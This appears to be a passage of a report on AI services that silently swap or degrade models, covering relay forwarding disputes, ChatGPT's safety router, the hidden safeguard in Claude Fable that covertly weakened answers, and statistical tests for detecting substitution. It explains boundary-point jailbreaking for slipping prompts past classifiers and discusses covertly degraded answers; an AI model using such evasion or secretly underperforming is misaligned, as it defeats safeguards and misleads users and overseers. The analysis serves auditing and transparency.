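Other Chinese statements from the period are about distillation. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a Guinness record, because Fable had come out only two weeks before K3. His argument about timing doesn't rebut the later allegation, which concerns customer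 requests sent mostly to Opus.

China's Commerce Ministry also rejected a distillation claim by US security agencies, saying it had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry's reply was already in the news on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its accusation about forwarding.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened an inquiry in response to the allegation. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the inquiry, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's account. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, summarising Western reports, said officials had visited both companies'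 offices and questioned executives and other employees. The government was worried that military, police and business data had reached an American company in breach of Chinese data-security rules.

The inquiry does not confirm the allegation. It concerns where the data went, so the regulator could punish the companies without considering whether customers should have known which model was answering. As of 22 September, the inquiry was open and the regulator had not decided on a penalty. The regulator can order products off the market, but China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported on 27 October that Moonshot had released a new version.

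### What customers lost

The most serious losses involve confidential data. Anthropic describes an engineer who used Kimi to build an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The requests contained internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies, and Moonshot allegedly forwarded them to Claude. In the DeepSeek case, an employee of a Chinese technology company revealed the specifications and strategy of its flagship AI programme. An IT operator exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

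People who never used either service were also affected. The user with suspected military links sent data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu about one person's movements. In another example, engineers used DeepSeek while building a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

These customers chose to send their data to Moonshot or DeepSeek. If Anthropic is right, the data also passed through a proxy service they hadn't chosen, whose operator could have kept or sold it, and Anthropic's investigators saw enough of it to describe it publicly. A company can replace leaked credentials only if it knows about the leak.

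Forwarding could also affect the quality of answers in future. US security agencies have advised AI developers to alter their responses to suspected distillation attempts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. If a developer did this to a forwarded request, an ordinary customer could receive the altered answer and blame Kimi or DeepSeek for it.

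Customers also lose an accurate picture of what the advertised model can do. Suppose Kimi would complete 60% of a company's coding tasks and Claude would complete 80%. If Moonshot forwards one request in 100 to Claude at random, the company will measure a success rate of 60.2%, which is close enough to Kimi's real ability for most purposes. But if Moonshot forwards all of the company's requests, the measured rate will be 80%. The company might then download Kimi's weights, run the model on its own machines, and be surprised when the success rate falls to 60%.

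Nobody can calculate the distortion without knowing how many requests Moonshot forwarded and how it chose them. If it chose the hardest tasks, even a small share could affect Kimi's reputation for difficult work. Other hosts could also look worse, because Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier compares them with Moonshot's own service, though Anthropic does not allege that Claude answered any of the verifier's test requests.

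### Reflection 70B and Composer 2

Claude was also the suspected substitute in a dispute over Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up behind the writing tool HyperWrite, announced it in September 2024 as the world's best open model. Outside testers who ran the published weights couldn't reproduce the advertised scores. A test service run by Shumer's partner did better, but users found signs that it was passing requests to Claude. For example, it seemed to remove the word "Claude" from its replies.

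Sahil Chaudhary, who ran the service and whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied using another company's model. The users could see only the replies, so their evidence was weaker than Anthropic's evidence against Moonshot. A model trained on Claude's answers might also have called itself Claude, and its operator might have filtered out the name to avoid confusion.

In a different kind of case, Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. After a user spotted a Kimi name in the model's identifier, Cursor acknowledged the origin and said it should have disclosed it at launch.

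Cursor had trained the Kimi model further and sold the result as Composer 2. It did not disclose the model's origin, but customers who selected Composer 2 did receive it, so this was not model substitution. The omission could still matter to a company that prohibits Chinese models or wants to check a model's licence. Comparing a customer's answers with those of the genuine Composer 2 would not have revealed the origin, because both sets of answers came from the same model.

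## Apps and AI companies that switch models on their own customers

Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic still depend on the company to run the model they chose. In 2025 and 2026, both companies sent some customers' messages to other models for safety reasons. Anthropic also launched a safeguard that weakened some of Claude's answers without telling the recipients. Both companies had published some kind of notice, so much of the dispute was about whether a notice in a document is enough.

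### Faults that can pass for a switch

Answers can get worse without anyone deciding to change them. In the late summer of 2025, users complained that Claude had deteriorated, and some suspected that Anthropic was doing it on purpose. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic blamed three bugs in the systems that run the model. InfoQ (2025) summarised them:

- A routing error involving the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August.
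- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model generated tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that shortlists the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

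Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to an earlier status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September. That is compatible with 16% in the worst hour, but a developer who tested the model during that hour would have got a misleading result.

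Outsiders can't verify that nobody at Anthropic chose to lower quality, but the dates and technical causes in its account make it more believable than a bare denial. Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", a line Willison quoted at the time. That promise doesn't cover reducing quality because of a request's topic, which is why Anthropic weakened some answers nine months later.

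In *Model silently switches to "Auto" after Build Plan completes*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the code editor switched from the model they had selected, Grok 4.5, to Auto each time it finished a build plan. In Auto, Cursor chooses the model. Cursor replied that this was a known bug, agreed that usage limits were not the cause, and advised the user to reselect the model each time.

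In the thread *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user made a broader accusation that Cursor was quietly downgrading models, which Cursor denied. Another user in the thread had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for its name through Anthropic's own API and got the answer "Sonnet 3.5". A customer who got that answer in Cursor could easily have mistaken it for proof of a swap.

Subscribers to the AI search service Perplexity made a similar accusation in November 2025. According to the blog of the software company remio, they had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but believed that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Google's Gemini Flash was answering under its name. Remio also reported that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly acknowledged that month that the service sometimes fell back to other models, and that he blamed an engineering bug for the interface misreporting which model had answered.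 So the subscribers were right that another model sometimes answered under the wrong name, but his response doesn't show that Perplexity did this to save money. Some users had already suspected a swap of GPT-5 in August, in the Hacker News discussion *Ask HN*, though they relied partly on the model's answers about its own identity.

### ChatGPT's safety router

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* recounts that many users demanded access to the older GPT-4o when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Paying customers could select GPT-4o, but in late September some of them found that another model was answering some of their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critic's account, dates the discovery to 27 September, when a post on X used technical data from the service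 to show that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

OpenAI confirmed the practice almost at once. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a new safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle these topics with extra care. It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

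OpenAI had announced a router at the start of September, but for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description covered far more conversations, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that his description left unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. Someone who had read the first announcement might have expected a switch during a crisis, but not while writing a sad story.

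Asking ChatGPT for the model's name is also a poor substitute for a notice. The router picks a model for each message, so it could send an emotional message to GPT-5 and the follow-up question about the model's name to GPT-4o. The answer "GPT-4o" would then correctly name the model handling the follow-up, but the user wanted to know which model had handled the emotional message.

OpenAI's help pages described a "Used GPT-5" label, but a user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) complained that the switch was very hard to see in the mobile app. The user also claimed to have screenshots of harmless prompts that had gone to GPT-5, and concluded that OpenAI was saving resources. Such screenshots would show that the router was rerouting the wrong messages but not why, because an oversensitive classifier (a program that sorts requests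 into categories) would produce the same result.

Customers couldn't turn the router off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In another forum thread, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that the replacement was more limited and was disrupting ongoing projects. OpenAI had a serious reason for the router, because a careless answer can harm someone in distress, and BusinessGhana reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features. The company gave itself 120 days to improve them. The risk to people in distress justifies using a different model for some messages, but it doesn't explain why the label should be hard to find.

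### Codex and the risk of cyberattacks

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding agent, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity, a first for one of its launches (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A model that finds security holes can help both defenders and attackers, so OpenAI combined stricter safeguards for everyone with a programme that gives defenders wider access (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

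The announcement warned that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted", but this gave developers little idea of what would happen to their requests. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide from the end of April, when a classifier flagged a request, OpenAI sent all of it to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. If the classifier flagged the same customer repeatedly, OpenAI could send all of that customer's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security. This lasted until the customer cleared the flags through the Trusted Access programme or the restriction expired.

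According to the guide, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the model's name also appeared in the API response logs. A developer who saw GPT-5.2 in the logs could give the answer less weight, rewrite the request or apply for access.

The classifier often made mistakes. There were dozens of complaints on Codex's public GitHub page about legitimate work being flagged, according to the guide. A bug also led OpenAI to flag some customers wrongly in February, though OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, according to a comment under a Hacker News post by usefulposter. The notices gave customers something specific to report when these errors happened.

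### Claude Fable's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for vetted partners, but adds safeguards for public use. The launch post listed three areas in which classifiers would pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever this happened.

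A fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage. If a classifier detected work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. The user would not be told. The passage named three possible methods:

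- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding instructions the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, to change the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

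Whether a method changed the model's weights hardly mattered to someone who needed a good answer. The first two methods leave the weights unchanged, so a customer would still be using Fable in the narrow sense. The third produces a slightly different version of the model under the same name.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also expected some people to ignore its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would work against them too.

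#### The backlash and the reversal

Users learned about the safeguard from the document rather than from Fable's answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with pointing out the passage. Criticism spread within hours of the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "shockingly hostile".

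Critics raised separate objections to the restriction and to its secrecy. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. That objection would apply equally to an open refusal. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, was more concerned about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, though he found them frustrating, and called the hidden filter the damaging part.

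Within two days Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy, but kept the restriction. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why.

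Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Claude's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the change. The default suits researchers because they can't mistake a blocked request for one of Fable's answers.

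The visible version is more of a substitution than the hidden one, because an entirely different model now answers, but users are told about it. It also affects more harmless work. One commenter on the LessWrong post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the answer was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told.

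Anthropic has since kept visible fallback for other subjects. In an August post about Fable's biology safeguards, Anthropic said that the model still passed requests about subjects such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, warned that the new model's cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless requests, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

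### Should a company warn the people it suspects?

A warning can help an attacker by showing which prompts a safeguard catches. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute. A program repeatedly rewords a prompt and checks whether the classifier flags it, until it finds wording that gets through. The method depends on a clear result from each attempt. If the safeguard gives a slightly worse answer instead of a warning, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slower and less certain.

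Secrecy may also protect innocent users. If Anthropic is right that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, fewer of them will run into it. The original card estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Particular customers could be affected far more than that average suggests. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests and accounted for all the affected ones, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the share would be 3%, which could still be enough to ruin a long project.

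Other customers couldn't be sure that they weren't among the 0.1%. The line between building a frontier model and studying one is blurred, especially in safety research, where people also train models and examine their internal workings. The LessWrong post describes conversations with many friends in that field, almost none of whom could work out whether the safeguard applied to them. The policy was meant to slow down reckless developers, but it made these safety researchers reluctant to use Fable at all.

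Hidden errors are also harder to correct. When a visible filter blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the company can adjust the filter. Users don't know to report a hidden filter's mistakes, so Anthropic's estimate of very few false alarms lacked an important check. The company could also have widened the safeguard later without customers noticing.

It is less clear whether secrecy would have fooled the intended targets. One commenter on the post argued that a well-funded Chinese laboratory would learn to recognise weakened answers after studying the pattern for a few hours. Another replied that this might be difficult for someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research. The second commenter has a point, but Anthropic had already disclosed the safeguard and the kinds of work it covered. A laboratory that read the card could compare Fable's answers with another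 model's, or give Fable harmless tasks that needed similar skills.

It is also hard to see why AI development needed a secret safeguard when Anthropic used visible fallback for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where an attacker who learned from the warnings could kill people. Anthropic answered that a robust visible filter takes time to build, but that explains the timing of the release more than the need for secrecy.

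OpenAI's approach with Codex is one possible compromise. It tells customers when it has rerouted a request but restricts accounts that are repeatedly flagged, so an attacker can't test thousands of prompts from one account without consequences. This wouldn't stop a determined group, because attackers can open more accounts, as Chinese relay operators do. It also penalizes honest security researchers whose ordinary work looks suspicious, but they know that it is happening and can apply for access. For the safeguards described here, the benefit of secrecy seems too small to justify leaving honest users unable to tell whether a problem comes from a policy or a technical failure.

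### A notice in a document and a notice on the message

To decide whether to trust an answer, customers need a notice attached to that message, because a general notice only helps them decide whether to use the service.

| Case | General notice | Notice on the message |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Blog post about acute distress, then a broader statement | A label that was hard to see in the mobile app, according to a user |
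| Codex, by April 2026 | Statement that monitoring might affect security work | Notice in the product and model name in the logs |
| Fable at launch | One passage in a 319-page system card | None |
| Fable after the reversal | Revised system card | Notice in Claude's apps, reason for the refusal in the API |

Fable's general notice precisely stated the methods and the expected share of traffic. But the launch post, which far more people would read, listed three safeguards and promised to tell users about each switch, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that there were no other safeguards. ChatGPT's first notice was easier to find but described a narrower policy than the one users encountered.

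Even a prominent general notice that an unspecified share of answers is deliberately weakened can leave customers less sure why they got a bad answer, because they can't tell whether it was one of the weakened ones. If the company instead puts a notice on each affected message, customers can infer that the other answers are the model's normal work, provided the company is honest and its software attaches the notice every time.

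### Forethought's case for guarantees at the time of use

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it is falling short, and should not deceptively hold back.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that Fable's safeguard plausibly broke this commitment without any change to the model's training. A company can train an honest model and then add software that makes its answers misleading in selected cases. Training documents can't rule this out, because they cover the company's aims in making the model but not everything the company does when a customer uses it.

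Forethought is more worried about what other companies could do with the same technique. Software could make an honest model less honest about a sensitive subject, or make an impartial one favour a company or a government, and could do so only for members of one political party or for a single person. Such a change would be quick to introduce and remove, and few people would be able to notice it. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech might ask AI companies for similar favours.

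Forethought proposes that companies promise to disclose prominently any intervention that alters answers under certain conditions. An employee who found a hidden one would then have a clear reason to blow the whistle. Alternatively, a company could publish a "system spec", which would extend the promises in its training documents to the whole service, including classifiers, added instructions and routers. Forethought admits such pledges offer rather weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

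The proposal correctly applies the pledge to the complete service, which is what the customer needs. The word "undisclosed" weakens it, because a company could announce prominently that it weakens some answers, then do so without marking them, and arguably still keep the pledge. Fable's users would have heard about the policy sooner but still wouldn't have known which answers it affected. The pledge would be stronger if it also required a notice on every affected message. Verification will also be difficult, since a proof that covers only the weights could miss a hidden instruction.

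A company could still refuse to answer dangerous questions, or use a weaker model to answer them, as long as it said so.

### What customers lose

Researchers who test a model that sometimes falls back to another are measuring both models. In Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done through typed commands, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable, which has Mythos's weights, scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

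If the safeguard had picked tasks at random and Opus had done those tasks from the start, Fable's expected score would have been 0.791 × 88% + 0.209 × 82.7%, or about 86.9%. Its actual score was 84.3%, which is 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, switching models partway through may have caused problems, or the difference may be due to chance. Because Anthropic published the fallback rate, readers know that the 84.3% describes Fable with its safeguards and not the full ability of its weights. Without that rate, they could have concluded that Mythos and Fable had different weights, or that Fable was worse at this kind of work.

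The same mistake could spoil an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to write code for a new training method and a hidden safeguard weakens the code. The method performs badly, so the researcher abandons it. If they had known the safeguard had intervened, they could have written that part themselves or used another model.

Failed work also costs money. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers worried they had spent tokens on a model that wasn't doing what they expected. A developer who then spends days looking for a bug in the wrong place may lose more than the tokens cost.

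Customers who have been through one hidden switch are likely to suspect others. Developers complained again in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented and fixed. That may well be true, but after the Fable episode, a developer who gets a poor answer has more reason to wonder whether it was deliberate, and an honest company has a harder time persuading customers that a fault was accidental.

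## Testing a service from the outside

Customers who suspect a switch can send the service questions and compare its replies with those of the genuine model, which they can reach through the official API or, if the model is open, by running the published weights. The tests range from ordinary exams to statistical comparisons of hundreds of answers. A seller who recognises a test can use the genuine model to answer it and still give everyone else the substitute.

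### Comparing benchmark scores

The simplest test is to run the same benchmark on the service and the official API with the same settings. This works for closed models, and it can expose a badly run service even when it uses the right model.

The main difficulty is that test scores vary by chance. If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, its score typically varies from run to run by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that is 2.8 percentage points. When a tester compares two services, both scores vary, so the typical error in the difference is about 4 points. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the gap reaches about 8 points.

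A partial swap can easily lower a service's benchmark score by too little to detect. If a seller sends 10% of requests to a model that scores 30 points lower, the average falls by only 3 points, and a tester would need nearly 3,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the seller's service and a reference service the same questions reduces that number somewhat, because hard questions tend to be hard for both.

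A benchmark can miss even a complete model swap if both models score about the same on it. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA tested Qwen2.5-7B, the small model whose fingerprint had matched what one seller sold as GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.93% on GPQA, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but 11 points lower than the official model on the AIME mathematics problems.

Many benchmark audits also set the model to output its most likely token every time. Gao and colleagues point out that this checks only that token, while customers usually receive answers sampled from the model's full probability distribution.

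### Fingerprinting with LLMmap

A fingerprint depends on how a model writes its answers rather than on their quality, which an exam measures. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a fingerprinting tool for security testers who want to know which model an application uses. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever hidden instructions it has. From about 50 candidate questions, the researchers selected a combination of eight that worked well together.

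Some of the most useful tests are asking the model who created it and requesting something harmful. Models refuse in characteristic words, and hidden instructions seldom change the refusal much. Even a false answer about who created the model can help identify it if the model gives that answer consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, said it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi.

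The test has four steps:

1. The tester sends the eight questions to the service.
2. Software turns each question and its answer into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. A small neural network combines them into a single vector of 384 numbers, the fingerprint. The researchers trained the network to give similar fingerprints to answers from the same model under different instructions, and different fingerprints to different models.
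4. The software compares the result with a library of stored fingerprints and names the nearest model.

Pasquini and colleagues measure nearness by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the service's fingerprint and v is one from the library. The product u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position in each vector, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The CISPA researchers used the straight-line distance between fingerprints instead, so in their audit a smaller number meant a closer match.

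The researchers tested LLMmap on 42 models, using instructions and settings absent from the network's training data. A version that could choose only among those 42 models was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. The version that searches a library was right 91% of the time, and 81% for models added to the library without retraining the network. The 81% figure matters because developers often release new models.

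LLMmap needs only text, so it works for closed models. It is less reliable with closely related models, and often confused Llama 3 70B with Smaug, a version of it that another company had trained further. A tester can add a separate check for models missing from the library, and the researchers' version was right about 82% of the time.

The error rates that Zhang and colleagues at CISPA reported for LLMmap come from three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones that they built themselves. The dishonest endpoints substituted the model on every request, so the 5% miss rate doesn't apply to a seller who substitutes it on only some.

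### Model Equality Testing

A tester can also leave aside the question of which model is answering and ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same one. For Model Equality Testing, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

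MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are, which Gao and colleagues do by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero.

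Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and each side answers four times. The trusted copy answers "blue" three times and "red" once, and the service answers "red" three times and "blue" once. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Half of the pairs within each set match, but only 6 of the 16 pairs across the sets (37.5%) do. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

The tester runs a permutation test to find out whether a distance of 0.25 is larger than chance would explain. The tester mixes the eight answers together, splits them at random into two groups of four, and measures the distance again. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give a distance of at least 0.25, so chance alone would produce such a result 49% of the time. With 40 answers on each side in the same proportions, fewer than one split in 10,000 would give a distance that large. Testers usually declare a difference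 when chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time, so about 5% of tests on a faithful service give a false alarm.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked copy. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected a switch to an unrelated model, and it detected switches within the Llama family about three-quarters of the time and a short round of further training more than half the time.

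An audit of this kind cost less than a dollar. A tester can use it on closed models by using the official API as the trusted copy, and can compare characters instead of tokens if the two models tokenize text differently. But the trials by Fang and colleagues showed that different instructions or settings can also cause a rejection.

### Token probabilities

Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, usually as a logarithm. These probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone. Two models may both reply "Paris" even though one gave that word a probability of 0.62 and the other 0.48.

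The tester needs probabilities for the same tokens from the service and a trusted copy. A simple measure of the difference is

D = (1/n) Σ |log p_i − log q_i|

where n is the number of tokens, p_i is the trusted copy's probability for the i-th token, and q_i is the service's. For the "Paris" example, using natural logarithms, the difference is about 0.26. Rounding inside the chips makes honest copies differ slightly too, so the tester first has to measure how much the numbers vary when nobody has changed the model.

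Many services don't return these probabilities, and others return them only for the 20 or so most likely tokens. To test a closed model, the tester also needs the official API to return them for comparison. The seller's server can fake these numbers, but matching the genuine model's numbers on a new prompt is hard without running that model.

Bruckner (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026) fingerprints models by the distribution of their single-token answers. A tester can estimate this distribution without the service's help by asking for a one-word answer many times and counting how often each reply appears. The estimate is coarse. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time, the share measured from 100 requests will typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

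### Why quantized copies and partial swaps escape

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues evaluated these kinds of tests against quantized copies, partial substitution and sellers who avoid detection on benchmarks. Text-only tests had trouble detecting subtle changes such as quantization, because the substitute's answers stay close to the original's. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available. Gao and colleagues had more success detecting quantized copies, but in simulations where nothing else differed between the two sets of answers. Someone testing a real host doesn't know all its settings and has to allow for other differences, which may affect the answers more than quantization does.

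A test that compares whole sets of answers needs far more data to detect substitution when the seller swaps only a small fraction of requests. If the seller swaps a fraction ε, the MMD is ε² times what it would be after a complete swap. Swapping half the requests reduces it to a quarter of that value, and swapping 10% reduces it to 1%.

Looking for individual odd answers can work better. If a seller swaps 10% of requests at random, the chance that at least one of 44 probes reaches the substitute is

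1 − (1 − 0.1)^44 ≈ 99%

The tester may still not notice, because the substitute may give a perfectly ordinary answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use a more general formula:

1 − (1 − εq)^m

Here ε is the fraction of requests swapped, q is the chance that a substitute's answer stands out, and m is the number of probes. If ε is 0.1 and half of the substitute's answers stand out, 44 probes give a 90% chance of receiving at least one that does, and 90 probes give a 99% chance. If only one in ten stands out, 44 probes give a 36% chance, and a 99% chance requires 459 probes.

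Genuine answers can look odd too. If 1% of them do, a set of 44 genuine answers will contain at least one odd answer 36% of the time. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how many odd answers are too many.

The same paper introduces IRIS, a test that prompts a model for random digits or short random strings. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each tends to be biased in its own way. The researchers mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter to imitate a seller who swaps 30% of requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the swap 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, because IRIS could not separate them well enough.

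IRIS needs only text and a trusted sample, so it works for closed models. It can also estimate the fraction of requests a seller sends to a substitute model, if that model is in IRIS's library. The researchers chose not to look for reduced reasoning because they assume a seller who charges by the token gains nothing from it. A seller who charges a flat fee does gain from it, so its customers would need another test.

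### Scoring how surprising each answer is

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, describes another way to find a few answers from a different model among many genuine ones. A partial swap leaves most answers unchanged and introduces a few that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write, whereas an honest host's temperature or other settings usually shift all of its answers in a similar way.

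The tester collects one answer to each of about 200 prompts, then runs the claimed model's weights over each answer to find the probability of every token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer, and s_t is the surprisal of the t-th token. H_t is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the claimed model at that position, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprisal. A typical answer from the claimed model scores near zero. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than average.

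Because the host's real settings are unknown, the tester next finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects every answer. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and choosing a value high enough to keep false alarms to about 5% under each.

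For the two models in the study, the thresholds were between five and eight answers out of 200. If a seller swaps 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. With a threshold of seven, about eight of those 20 must score above 3 for the tester to flag the seller, or fewer if some genuine answers also score above 3.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints for the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They assumed these endpoints were honest, based on published information and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models. The table gives the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, using the hosts' default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

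| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model from two sources, and the test detected the outside host's copy far more often. Part of what it detected may therefore have been how that host ran the model. A seller who replaced the new Qwen with a well-run copy of the previous one would probably pass the test.

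Quantized copies can also pass the test, which rarely flagged hosts with 4-bit weights when answers were short. In 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged a host that openly adds its own hidden instructions, but this doesn't mean that the host was running another model.

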